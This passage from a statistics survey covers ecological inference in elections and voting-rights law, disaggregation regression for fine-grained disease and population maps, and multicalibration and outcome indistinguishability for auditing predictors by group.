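Later work supports the critics on the central assumption. Kuriwaki and McCartan conclude that King's basic model relies on the same constancy assumption as Goodman's regression, because King's model draws every precinct's rates from the same distribution, whatever the precinct's composition. They say King's model often gives better estimates than the regression when that assumption is true.

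### Three explanations for the same totals

The totals alone cannot establish constancy, because in the example they fit at least three explanations. The table gives the support in A and B, assuming that the precincts have the same number of voters.

| Explanation | Precinct with 20% A | Precinct with 60% A | Both precincts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group votes the same way everywhere | 98% and 28% | 98% and 28% | 98% and 28% |
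| Support in both groups rises with A's share | 66% and 36% | 82% and 52% | 78% and 41% |
| Neighbors vote alike, whatever their group | 42% and 42% | 70% and 70% | 63% and 51% |

The last row is the *neighborhood model*, which Freedman and colleagues described in 1991. In the middle row, A's support is 30 points higher than B's in every precinct, and both groups' support rises by 4 points for every 10-point increase in A's share. Goodman's regression estimates a gap of 70 points.

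Data from more precincts would not help distinguish the three explanations, because under each of them the yes vote can be exactly 28% plus 0.7 times A's share, whatever that share is. A straight-line relationship between the yes vote and A's share is therefore not evidence for constancy, though a curved one would be evidence against it.

### Checking against voter files

North Carolina's public registration records list each voter's race and party, so researchers can add them up by precinct, make estimates from the totals, and check those estimates against the individual records. Kuriwaki and McCartan did this for 5.1 million registrants in 2,465 precincts. The actual share of Democrats was 19.5% among white registrants and 73.8% among Black registrants, a gap of 54 points. King's model estimated a gap of 72 points, putting the white share about 6 points too low and the Black share about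 12 points too high. The regression estimated that a negative share of Black registrants were Republicans.

All the methods overestimated the gap between white and Black voters. One reason is that Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the estimate for a hypothetical all-Black precinct.

Dividing voters into more categories can make estimates less accurate. A widely used method that extends King's approach to several parties misestimated the Democratic share among Black voters by over 40 points when Libertarians, 0.6% of registrants, had their own category.

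The error can also go the other way. Using anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that 5.2% of major-party presidential voters chose the opposite party for the House. Most methods underestimated this *ticket splitting*, typically by 2 or 3 points. In the Wisconsin district, the regression estimated that 9% of Joe Biden's voters split their tickets, but 16% did. Voters in lopsided precincts split their tickets least, and these precincts again have the most influence on the estimate.

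### Adjusting for differences between areas

If white voters in cities differ from white voters in the countryside, a researcher can compare precincts of the same type. McCartan and Kuriwaki formalize this as *coarsening at random*, the assumption that, among areas with the same observed characteristics, a group's average rate does not depend on the area's composition or size. This is weaker than constancy, which requires this independence across all areas.

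In an example with four precincts of equal size, support in the rural precincts is 60% in A and 30% in B, and support in the urban precincts is 90% in A and 60% in B.

| Precinct | Share of A | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 10% | 33% |
| Rural | 30% | 39% |
| Urban | 50% | 75% |
| Urban | 70% | 81% |

A single line fitted to all four precincts gives 111% for A and 21% for B. Fitting separate lines to the rural and urban precincts recovers the correct rates. Weighting those rates by where each group's members live gives overall rates of 82.5% for A and 40% for B.

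With many characteristics, the researcher cannot fit a separate line for every combination. The assumption simplifies the problem because the yes vote must still be linear in the group shares, and only the slopes can depend on the characteristics. McCartan and Kuriwaki fit those slopes with a flexible regression, then add a correction that reweights the regression's errors. The resulting estimate is consistent if at least one of the two, the regression or the weights, is correct.

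The method was tested on party registration in 1,759 Miami precincts, where Cuban Americans are much more Republican than other Hispanic voters. Without adjustment, the regression overestimated Republican registration by 9 points among both white and Hispanic voters and gave negative estimates for Black and Asian voters. Adjusting for Cuban origin, income, age, past election results and other characteristics reduced the errors to 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. Estimates for individual precincts were much less accurate, with typical errors of 7 points for white voters and 14 for Asian voters.

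In North Carolina the adjustment helped less. It cut the error in the estimated gap between white and Black voters by 6 points, and the estimate for Black Democrats was still too high. The 95% interval for white Democrats, 15.9% to 19.1%, just missed the true 19.5%. Adjustment can also be difficult because characteristics that explain voting often explain where groups live, so controlling for them leaves little variation in group composition to learn from. For the Wallace vote, a natural characteristic to control for is the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860, but it predicts the Black share so well that the regression becomes highly unstable.

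### How large a hidden factor would have to be

Researchers can never be sure that they have included every relevant characteristic. A *sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an omitted one would have to be to change the conclusion. McCartan and Kuriwaki prove that the resulting bias is at most

ρ S C_γ C_α.

S comes from the data, and ρ is a correlation, so it cannot exceed 1. C_γ² is the share of the unexplained variation in the area totals that the hidden factor accounts for. C_α increases roughly with the share of the unexplained variation in group composition that the hidden factor accounts for.

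They applied this to air pollution across about 32,000 ZIP code areas. Among people in households earning under $20,000, they estimated that nonwhite people were exposed to 2 more micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter than white people. To erase this difference, a hidden factor would have to reach only about 3% on at least one of the two scales. To judge whether that is likely, they left out each observed characteristic in turn. A hidden factor as strong as education, poverty or population density would probably not reverse the result, but one as strong as geographic location easily could.

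In North Carolina, omitting any one observed characteristic shifted the estimated racial gap by less than 10 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan therefore remain confident that registration is racially polarized, even though their estimate is too large. These comparisons are only a guide, since a hidden factor could be stronger than any measured one.

McCartan and Kuriwaki also propose a direct test, which looks for curvature in the relationship between group shares and totals. The test has limited power, and they recommend relying mainly on the sensitivity analysis.

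### Voting-rights cases

In the United States, courts have relied on ecological inference for decades. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits voting practices that result in a denial or abridgement of the right to vote because of race. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, this includes practices that weaken a minority's voting power. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), plaintiffs challenging a district map had to show three things first:

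- The minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district.
- Its members voted cohesively.
- The majority voted as a bloc against the minority's preferred candidates.

Experts estimated the voting patterns from precinct returns and census data.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) changed what those estimates can prove. In a 6–3 decision on April 29, the Court ruled that plaintiffs must control for party affiliation and show racial bloc voting that partisanship cannot explain. It rejected earlier evidence that Black and white voters in Louisiana consistently supported different candidates, because the analysis had not controlled for party. The Court reasoned that plaintiffs must separate race from politics because federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. A map now violates Section 2 only if the evidence strongly suggests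 that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

Strength In Numbers (2026), a political data site, objects that party is largely a consequence of race in modern America, so controlling for party removes much of the polarization the analysis is supposed to measure. The objection is statistically sound if the goal is to measure how differently the races vote, but the Court now asks whether race matters apart from party, so the dispute is mainly about what the law should prohibit. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the new requirements "eviscerate the law", according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*.

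Controlling for party differs from McCartan and Kuriwaki's adjustment for area characteristics. They average the adjusted rates over all members of each group, so the result still measures the full difference between the groups, including any part that comes from party.

The new test is also harder to meet with precinct totals. An expert would need to estimate separately how Black Democrats, Black Republicans, white Democrats and white Republicans vote. In North Carolina, Black Republicans are about 0.6% of registrants, and estimates for such small groups are the least reliable. Primary elections avoid part of this problem, because everyone voting in a Democratic primary is choosing among Democrats. The Court cited *Gingles*, where the Democratic Party was racially divided, as a good example of the evidence it wants. Latner's *Controlling For Party Affiliation* instead compares how many votes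 Black and white voters waste within each party under Louisiana's earlier map. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate or if the winner did not need it. This approach still begins with an estimate of how each race votes.

Lower courts have already applied the decision to earlier rulings. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that the decision overturned a victory over the districts for Mississippi's supreme court, though the plaintiffs plan to continue. In August, a federal appeals court sent a successful challenge to Georgia's maps back for reconsideration (Rice, *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters' redistricting win in Georgia*). Section 2 remains in force in late 2026, but an ecological estimate that Black and white voters prefer different parties is no longer enough to establish bloc voting.

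## Disaggregation regression: fine-grained maps from area totals

Ecological inference usually produces an average for each group of people, but public health agencies often need a rate for each place. Officials in a district might count 120 malaria cases among 10,000 residents, while a program that hands out bed nets needs to know where in the district the risk is highest. *Disaggregation regression* estimates the rate in every small cell of a map, often 1 km across, from totals for much larger areas and from *covariates*, features such as temperature and elevation that satellites or surveys record for each cell. Each cell is an instance, each district is a bag, and the label is a count.

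### Three cells and 120 cases

The usual model for the rate rᵢ in cell i is

log rᵢ = β₀ + β·xᵢ + f(sᵢ).

Here xᵢ contains the covariates and sᵢ is the cell's location. The logarithm is the *link function*, which keeps the rate positive and makes the covariates' effects multiply. The spatial term f varies smoothly across the map and represents unmeasured influences. Apart from this term, the model assumes a stable label rule, meaning that the same covariates have the same effect in every district.

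If Nᵢ people live in cell i, the expected number of cases in a district is the sum of Nᵢrᵢ over its cells. The model treats the case counts in the cells as independent Poisson variables, the standard choice for counts of rare events. A sum of independent Poisson variables is also Poisson, so the learner can compute the probability of the district's total without knowing any cell's count.

Suppose the only covariate is a wetness score, the rate is 5 per 1,000 at a score of 0, and each extra point doubles the rate.

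| Cell | Residents | Wetness | Rate per 1,000 | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 5,000 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 3,000 | 2 | 20 | 60 |

These add up to 120. If officials had counted 144 cases instead, a mapmaker could keep the shares and assign 12, 60 and 72. *Where and why malaria persists in heterogeneous transmission settings* splits the malaria cases at each health facility in this way, weighting each cell by its relative risk times the number of residents who attend the facility.

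### Fitting a sum of exponentials

The log of a district's expected total is the log of a sum of exponentials, which is not linear in the unknowns. If each cell had its own count, the log of each expected count would be a weighted sum of the unknowns, and standard software could fit the model.

Averaging the covariates over the district would avoid this problem but give the wrong answer. In the example, the average wetness per resident is 1.1, which gives a rate of 10.7 per 1,000, or 107 cases instead of 120. In a simulation in *Variational Learning on Aggregate Outputs with Gaussian Processes* (Law, Sejdinovic and colleagues, 2018), a model trained on averaged covariates predicted individual rates less accurately than assuming a constant rate within each bag.

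The R package *disaggregation* (Nandi, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sum and uses a *Laplace approximation*. It finds the most probable values of the spatial term, then replaces the distribution around that peak with a Gaussian with the same curvature. It stores the spatial term at the corners of a mesh of triangles, which keeps the number of unknowns manageable. Priors pull the spatial term toward a flat surface unless the data support something else. The package also gives each district its own random effect to absorb differences that neither the covariates nor the spatial term explain.

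In *Areal Disaggregation*, Wu, Lindgren and Hanson (2026) instead replace the log of the sum with a linear approximation around the current estimate, fit the model with standard software, and repeat until the estimate converges.

Law and colleagues model the log rate with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible distribution over smooth functions of the covariates and the location. Their malaria data had 957 areas and more than a million cells, so they describe the process by its values at a few hundred landmark points. They choose the Gaussian distribution over those values that maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the totals. This requires the average of log Σ Nᵢe^(vᵢ) over the uncertain log rates vᵢ. That average has no simple formula, so they bound it from below by log Σ Nᵢe^(mᵢ), where mᵢ is the mean of vᵢ.

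The replacement ignores how uncertain the vᵢ are, while another term in the objective still penalizes uncertainty, which probably pushes the model toward overconfidence. In the simulation, this version predicted about as well as one that squares the Gaussian process instead of exponentiating it, but its uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated, while the squared version's were generally good.

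### What determines the pattern inside a district

The 120 cases alone cannot show that wetness matters, because a constant rate of 12 per 1,000 fits them just as well. Suppose a second district also has 10,000 residents, of whom 6,000 live at a wetness of 0, 3,000 at 1 and 1,000 at 2. The doubling rule predicts 80 cases there, while a constant rate predicts the same number in both districts. If officials count 120 cases in the first district and 80 in the second, these totals are about 56 times more probable under the doubling rule than under the best-fitting constant rate. But an unmeasured difference between the two districts could produce the same gap, so the learner needs many districts.

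The method fails when a covariate varies only within districts. If half of the residents of every district live near a river, the totals determine only the average of the two rates, near the river and away from it, as in the earlier bags with equal numbers of types a and b. Because the prior on the coefficients favors values near zero, the map would show almost no effect of rivers, however large the true effect.

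The spatial term can add some detail without covariates. If a district lies between one with a high rate to the north and one with a low rate to the south, a smooth surface will slope downward from north to south inside it. But the spatial term cannot reveal a pattern much narrower than a district, such as a strip along a river.

Wu and colleagues simulated birth rates in Kenya's 290 constituencies to test which kinds of variation can be recovered from survey data labeled only with the 47 counties. When measured covariates and smooth hidden ones caused the differences between constituencies, the correlation between estimated and true rates within counties was close to one. Accuracy fell sharply when they gave each constituency its own independent deviation, which cannot be inferred from county data. In that case, a model with access to constituency data did better.

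### How district size affects the map

*A simulation study of disaggregation regression for spatial disease mapping* (Arambepola, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) tests the Poisson model on artificial malaria cases in India and Madagascar, generated from real maps of elevation, temperature and similar variables. The model always received six covariates. In some runs only these affected risk, and in others risk also depended on six or nine more that the model did not receive.

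When no covariates were hidden, the maps were accurate even for large districts. When some were hidden, accuracy depended on district size. For the largest districts, which average 98,000 square kilometers in India and 27,000 in Madagascar, the map was sometimes less accurate than giving every cell its district's rate. This happened in 35% of runs in India and 18% in Madagascar with six hidden covariates, and in 45% and 35% with nine. For the smallest districts, which average 1,400 square kilometers in India and 400 in Madagascar, the map was more accurate than the district rate in the large majority of runs, though often only slightly.

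Arambepola and colleagues also checked whether they could detect a bad map by predicting the totals of held-out districts. The correlation between accuracy on districts and accuracy on cells was 0.52. Of roughly the worst tenth of maps, more than half still had a correlation above 0.75 between predicted and actual district rates.

### Checks against real cases

Disaggregation regression is mostly used where cell-level data are missing, so its maps can rarely be checked against such data. Swaziland (now Eswatini) was an exception because health workers recorded where malaria patients lived. Sturrock, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *Fine-scale malaria risk mapping from routine aggregated case data*, trained a similar model on totals from 142 health-facility catchments with 221 cases. The model also accounted for people being less likely to visit a facility far from home. They compared the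 predicted risk at patients' homes with the risk at 10,000 random locations, mostly in populated areas, and got an AUC of 0.84. This result is encouraging but somewhat optimistic, because the same patients made up the training totals and part of the AUC reflects differences between catchments that the totals already show.

In *Inferring the regional distribution of Visceral Leishmaniasis incidence*, Nightingale, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on this parasitic disease, which is spread by sand flies, in the Indian state of Bihar. They fitted the R package to totals for 534 blocks and compared its estimates with the cases in 44,794 villages. The estimates were no better than giving every village its block's rate.

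Aggregation was only one reason. There were 3,609 cases in just 1,900 villages, and within most blocks, neighboring villages had little in common. A random forest trained directly on village data explained only about 6.6% of the variation between villages. Village counts also depend on where health workers search for cases, and they search more in villages with earlier cases. Perhaps no method could have predicted these counts from satellite data.

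Additional data can help when they describe individual places. Lucas, Nandi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving disaggregation models of malaria incidence by ensembling non-linear models of prevalence*, argue that district totals contain too little information to fit complex nonlinear models. They first train such models on surveys that measured infection at known locations, then use the models' predictions in the disaggregation regression. According to Nightingale and colleagues, this was more accurate than using the raw covariates.

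### Population maps from satellite images

Population maps are easier to check because some censuses publish counts for very small areas. *Puffin* (Jobanputra, Vollmer and Großmann, 2026) predicts population from satellite images, which a pretrained model has condensed into 64 numbers per location. A small neural network turns these numbers into a mean and a variance for each cell. Summing these over a region's cells gives the region's mean and variance, and training maximizes the probability of the known regional totals.

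To make a map, Puffin adjusts its cell predictions to match each area's total, and it adjusts the most uncertain cells the most. If it predicts 10, 40 and 50 people for an area's three cells, with variances of 20, 30 and 50, and the true total is 120, it distributes the missing 20 people in proportion to the variances, giving estimates of 14, 46 and 60.

Jobanputra and colleagues measure the share of variation within regions that the map explains. An even split scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. In Germany, the score was 0.84 for dividing 10 km squares into 5 km squares, but 0.36 for dividing them into 100 m squares. At the finest scale, satellite images show roofs but not how many people live under them. A version of Goodman's regression with the same inputs averaged 0.54 over all combinations of sizes, compared with 0.56 for Puffin.

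The gap was much larger in the United States, where the small units are irregular census blocks of very different sizes.

| Quantity | Known totals | Predicted units | Goodman-style regression | Puffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | census tracts | blocks | −1.04 | 0.38 |
| Jobs | census tracts | blocks | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Votes cast | counties | precincts | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| Gun violence incidents | census tracts | blocks | −0.08 | 0.01 |

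A negative score means an even split would have been better. Election officials draw precincts around voters, so a small urban precinct and a huge rural one can have similar turnout, which makes the images misleading. Gun violence is so rare that 97% of blocks had no incidents.

In Berlin, which had only 73 training regions of 10 km, the error on small cells began to rise after about 100 passes through the data, but the error on held-out regional totals kept falling until pass 485. Using those totals to decide when to stop would have led to training for too long.

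### How often the intervals contain the truth

Puffin's uncorrected 90% intervals were too narrow. Jobanputra and colleagues widen them with a factor computed from the errors in a sample of cells, which requires real counts for those cells. After this correction, the intervals contained the true value in 87% to 93% of cells across all tests. A factor from one dataset did not work for another resolution or type of unit, so a country with no fine-grained counts could use the map but not its intervals.

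Good coverage is also weak evidence that a map is good. The gun violence intervals had 90% coverage even though the estimates were barely better than an even split.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the intervals contained the truth slightly more often than they should, which they consider appropriate for a method that extrapolates from large areas to small ones. They also tested the method on a real 2022 survey by hiding the constituencies from it. Its estimates had a correlation above 0.9 across the whole country with those from a model that used the constituencies, but only 0.52 to 0.55 within counties. Much of the national agreement therefore came from differences between counties, which the county data already contained.

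### Redrawing the districts

District boundaries are usually administrative choices, and different boundaries can give different results from the same cases. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Results can change with the size of the areas (the *scale effect*) or with how areas of the same size are drawn (the *zoning effect*).

Take four cells with 1,000 residents each:

| | West | East |
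|---|---|---|
| North | wetness 1, 10 cases | wetness 2, 6 cases |
| South | wetness 2, 14 cases | wetness 3, 10 cases |

If the northern cells form one district and the southern cells another, the wetter district has 24 cases and the drier one 16. In a model trained on these totals, risk rises with wetness. If the districts are instead the western and eastern cells, the wetter one has 16 cases and the drier one 24, so risk falls with wetness in the model. Across the four separate cells, wetness and cases are uncorrelated.

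Modeling the rate in each cell is meant to avoid this problem, and it does if the covariates include everything that matters. New boundaries then change the precision of the estimates but not the values they converge to. In the example, an unmeasured factor raises the risk in the south and lowers it in the east, and each set of boundaries mixes its effect with that of wetness differently. The scale effect also depended on missing covariates in Arambepola and colleagues' results, where district size made little difference until they hid some covariates.

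Economists face the problem too. In *Measuring growth and convergence at the mesoscale* (2026), the estimated speed at which poorer areas catch up with richer ones differs sharply between small administrative units and whole countries. *Beyond city pairs* (2026) isolates the zoning effect by comparing official regions with 200 random maps at each of three scales, keeping the number of regions per country the same. A statistic describing how the regions' growth rates depend on one another fell within the middle 95% of the random values at every scale. The official boundaries were therefore not unusual, but the statistic still varied with where the boundaries were drawn.

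A disease mapper who has totals for small areas can run a similar check by merging the areas into larger districts in several ways and refitting the model each time. If a cell's estimated rate changes by much more than its uncertainty interval would suggest, the model is probably missing an important covariate.

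## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability: testing predictions by groups

To decide whether to trust a finished classifier or map, an auditor can compare its average prediction with the observed share of positives, first for the whole population and then for smaller groups. Testing smaller groups can expose more mistakes.

### Four checks

Let h be the predictor, τ a tolerance such as 0.05, and C a collection of groups that may overlap.

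- h is *correct on average* if |E[h(x)] − p| ≤ τ.
- h is *calibrated* if |E[y | h(x) = v] − v| ≤ τ for every score v. Of the emails with a score of 0.2, about 20% should be spam.
- h is *multiaccurate* if |E[h(x) − y | x in S]| ≤ τ for every group S in C.
- h is *multicalibrated* if |E[y | h(x) = v, x in S] − v| ≤ τ for every group S in C and every score v.

Suppose a law firm and a school each receive 400 emails and use the same spam filter, which gives every email a score of 0.2 or 0.6.

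| Emails | Score | Number | Spam at the law firm | Spam at the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attachment | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| With attachment | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Without attachment | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Without attachment | 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 50 |

In both places, 40 of the 200 emails with a score of 0.2 are spam, and so are 120 of the 200 with a score of 0.6. The filter is therefore calibrated and correct on average. At the law firm, it predicts 80 spam emails with attachments when there are 60, and 80 without attachments when there are 100. Its average prediction is 10 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second, so it is not multiaccurate. At the school, the totals for both groups are right, so the filter is multiaccurate. It is not multicalibrated, because an email with a score of 0.6 is spam 70% of the time if it has an attachment and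 50% of the time if it does not.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) because they were concerned about discrimination. A lender could give every member of a poor community the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated within the community but would harm members who are likely to repay. If a simple rule can identify those members from their data, including them as a group in C prevents this. In the paper, C contains every group that a limited type of rule can define, such as all combinations of four features.

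C cannot contain every possible group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the instances a predictor gets wrong also form a group, and that an imperfect predictor will nearly always fail on it.

### Repairing a predictor

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes a predictor multicalibrated:

1. Divide the scores into levels, for example of width 0.1. Each combination of a group and a level is a cell.
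2. In each cell that is not too small, compare the average score with the share of positives.
3. If the gap δ is larger than the tolerance, add δ to every score in the cell, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until no cell has a gap above the tolerance.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap and scores move between levels, so correcting one group can miscalibrate another. For example, raising the scores of emails with attachments also changes the average score of emails from new senders.

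The procedure still ends, because every shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities η(x). In a cell with r instances, δ is the average of η(x) − h(x), so the sum of squared errors falls by

Σ(η − h)² − Σ(η − h − δ)² = 2δ Σ(η − h) − rδ² = rδ².

Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the error. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the number of shifts is limited. At the law firm, each of the four cells has a gap of 10 percentage points, so each shift lowers the sum of squared errors by 100 × 0.1² = 1. Measured against the actual labels, the sum falls from 80 to 76.

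The limit can be large. Suppose every group contains at least 10% of the population, the tolerance is 0.1, and every score starts at 0.5. Multiaccuracy then takes at most 250 shifts. For multicalibration with ten score levels, ignoring cells with less than 1% of their group, the limit is 25,000. Both limits hold if the algorithm measures the gaps exactly. With a finite sample, each repair affects which cells the algorithm examines next, so it can end up fitting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by adding differentially private noise to the measurements, which limits how much the algorithm can learn about the particular sample.

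### Finding the group is a learning problem

An auditor can check 20 groups one by one. But with 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.7 million groups defined by the values of four features, and combinations of more features soon make an exhaustive search impractical.

The auditor can instead label each instance with its residual, y − h(x), and look for a rule that predicts these labels. If the filter underestimates spam in some group, the residuals there are positive on average, so the rule that defines the group correlates with them. This is an agnostic learning problem, and the auditor only needs *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance whenever a good one exists.

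Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm for either weak agnostic learning or multicalibration gives a fast algorithm for the other. Agnostic learning is hard for many classes of rules. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any general multicalibration algorithm must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

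Another way to test a predictor is to simulate the outcomes it implies. For each instance, draw a label ỹ that is 1 with probability h(x), and ask whether anyone can tell these labels from the real ones. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a predictor as *outcome indistinguishable* for a family of tests if every test A in the family satisfies

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ τ.

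Their example is a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes. There are four levels of access:

- *No access*: the board sees only each patient's features and outcome.
- *Sample access*: it also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients.
- *Oracle access*: it can ask for a prediction for any patient, including patients who are not in the files.
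- *Code access*: it can read the program itself.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the no-access level is essentially multiaccuracy and that sample access is essentially multicalibration. The spam filter illustrates why. At the law firm, the test "has an attachment and is spam" accepts 15% of the real emails and 20% of the simulated ones. At the school, it accepts 20% of both, so it does not distinguish them. A test that also uses the scores does: "has an attachment, scores 0.6 and is spam" accepts 17.5% of the school's real emails and 15% of its simulated ones.

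At the two lower levels, a predictor that passes every test doesn't have to be much more complex than the tests, no matter how complicated reality is. A repair algorithm can build it by adding one test at a time. With oracle access, each test can query the predictor, so each repair has to include a copy of the current predictor for every query. With ten queries per test, five repairs can require 100,000 copies.

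This growth is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct a sequence of problems, each harder than the last, in which a fast program can solve each problem if it can look up answers to the previous one. A test with oracle access can get those answers from the predictor, so it can check the predictor's answers to problems it could not solve alone. To pass, the predictor must be able to solve the hardest problem. The proof assumes there is no fast way to count the groups of k mutually connected points in a network as k grows. A second proof uses the milder assumption that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast randomized algorithm (BPP ≠ PSPACE), but it covers only much smaller tolerances. Code access is at least as demanding, because a test with the code can run the predictor itself.

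Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm. Past predictions alone support much weaker tests.

### One predictor for many losses

People who use the same predictions may worry about different errors. A law firm may lose a client if the filter hides a real email, while a school may worry more about malicious links. *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines a predictor that works for all of them. For every loss in a family, some simple transformation of its scores, such as a cutoff, must do about as well as the rule in a comparison class that minimizes that loss. The true probability η always has this property, and multicalibration with respect to the class is enough for convex losses. But according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), that approach takes many samples, and a weaker condition,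 calibration combined with multiaccuracy, is also sufficient.

The reverse does not hold, since *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor need not even be correct on average. Suppose half of all email is spam, a filter predicts 0.9 for every spam email and 0 for every legitimate one, and the comparison class contains only rules that treat all email alike. Users who block only email scored above a cutoff of 0.9 or higher block nothing, which is also the best uniform rule for them. Users with lower cutoffs block exactly the spam. The filter is therefore an omnipredictor for this class, but its average prediction is 45% instead of 50%.

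### What group totals can check

The table is for an auditor who knows the features and predictions of all instances but only totals of the labels. It shows which totals each check needs, and whether totals published before the predictor existed can be enough.

| Check | Totals needed | Are earlier totals enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on average | one for the population | yes |
| Multiaccuracy | one per group | yes, if the groups are known in advance |
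| Calibration | one per score level | generally not |
| Multicalibration | one per group and score level | generally not |

A model that matches every bag's proportion is multiaccurate with the bags as groups. It need not be calibrated, because the bags rarely match the groups of examples that share a score. For calibration, someone with the individual labels has to count the positives at each score level after the model has scored the examples. These counts also determine the error rate and the AUC. At both the law firm and the school, for example, blocking all emails with a score of 0.6 gives 80 false alarms and 40 misses, an error rate of 30%.

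The repair algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also needs no individual labels, only approximate sums over cells, which a hospital or ad platform could provide without sharing individual records. But the requested sums depend on earlier answers and the cells overlap, so exact answers could expose individuals, as with the overlapping totals in advertising. Some checks need more than these sums. For example, checking whether two members of a household tend to fall ill together requires data on their joint outcomes, which totals of individual outcomes do not contain.

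If nobody will count new cells, statistical assumptions can sometimes replace the missing totals. With random bags, the auditor can use EasyLLP's corrected labels, which are noisy but have the right average in every cell. With 20,000 emails in bags of 100, 40% of them spam, the estimated gap in a cell with a quarter of the emails has a standard error of about 6 points using the centered version of this correction, compared with 0.7 points using individual labels. For a cell with 1% of the emails, the standard error is about 34 points with the correction and 3.5 with individual labels.

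Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, do the same for two unlabeled sets with known class shares and for positive-unlabeled data. With a sample of known positives, the gap in a cell, as a share of the whole population, is

p × (share of known positives in the cell) − (average of h(x) over all unlabeled instances, counting those outside the cell as 0).

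At the school, 70 of the 160 spam emails, or 43.75%, have an attachment and a score of 0.6. With p = 0.4, they make up 17.5% of all email, while the filter predicts 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%. The gap is 2.5% of all email, or 10 percentage points within the cell. An auditor who used p = 0.36 would find a gap of only 3 points within the cell, so a small error in the class prior can hide most of the gap.

Futami and Ishida tested their estimates on four tabular datasets with six kinds of model. For both kinds of data, the estimates mostly agreed with those from true labels. Repairs based only on such data also reduced multicalibration error in many cases, including for image and text models. The experiments favor the method because the unlabeled sets came from labeled benchmarks, so Futami and Ishida could control the class shares. On real data, the method also needs stable class-conditional distributions,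 as do the training methods for two bags.

### How many labels multicalibration takes

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a predictor that gives everyone the overall share of positives is calibrated, and estimating that share takes only about 1/τ² labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/τ³ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as τ shrinks. For τ = 0.01, this is a million labels instead of 10,000, leaving out constants. Here τ limits the average gap over all score levels in the worst group. By the same measure, the guarantee for the 2018 version of the repair algorithm required about 1/τ⁷ labels.

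The lower bound uses a surprisingly small family of groups that forces the predictor to learn η itself instead of a coarse summary of it. If the number of groups stays fixed, the requirement returns to about 1/τ². For example, five groups divide the population into at most 32 combinations, and the learner can predict the average in each.

The rate of 1/τ³ also applies when a predictor makes forecasts one at a time and sees each outcome before the next forecast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over T forecasts must grow at least like T^(2/3), so the error per forecast cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/3). Ordinary calibration has a strictly better rate.

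More detailed forecasts need more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) studies predictors that report linked quantities, where an auditor can check one only if another is known. Its two-level examples need about 1/τ⁴ samples, and its three-level example needs about 1/τ⁵.

### When it helps in practice

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset, and measured the calibration error of the worst group. On most tabular datasets, the algorithms did not significantly improve small neural networks, because models that are calibrated overall tended to be calibrated within the groups too. The exception was mortgage data, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07. The algorithms also helped poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, but *isotonic regression*, a standard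 method that fits one rising curve from scores to observed frequencies and ignores groups, often did nearly as well.

The gains were larger for image and text models. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classifies tissue images. But on a dataset of online comments, it reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

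In theory, multicalibration barely lowers accuracy, but the repair needs labels that the model did not train on, and holding them out can make the model worse. On the mortgage data, the setting with the lowest group error held out 40% of the training data and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies another difficulty, that the algorithms round predictions to a limited set of levels at every step.

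The largest reported use is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not need a list of groups. It trains decision trees on the features and the model's own prediction, so the trees can find combinations of features and scores where the model is off. It repeats this with the corrected predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Hundreds of Meta's models use it, and together they make more than a million predictions per second.

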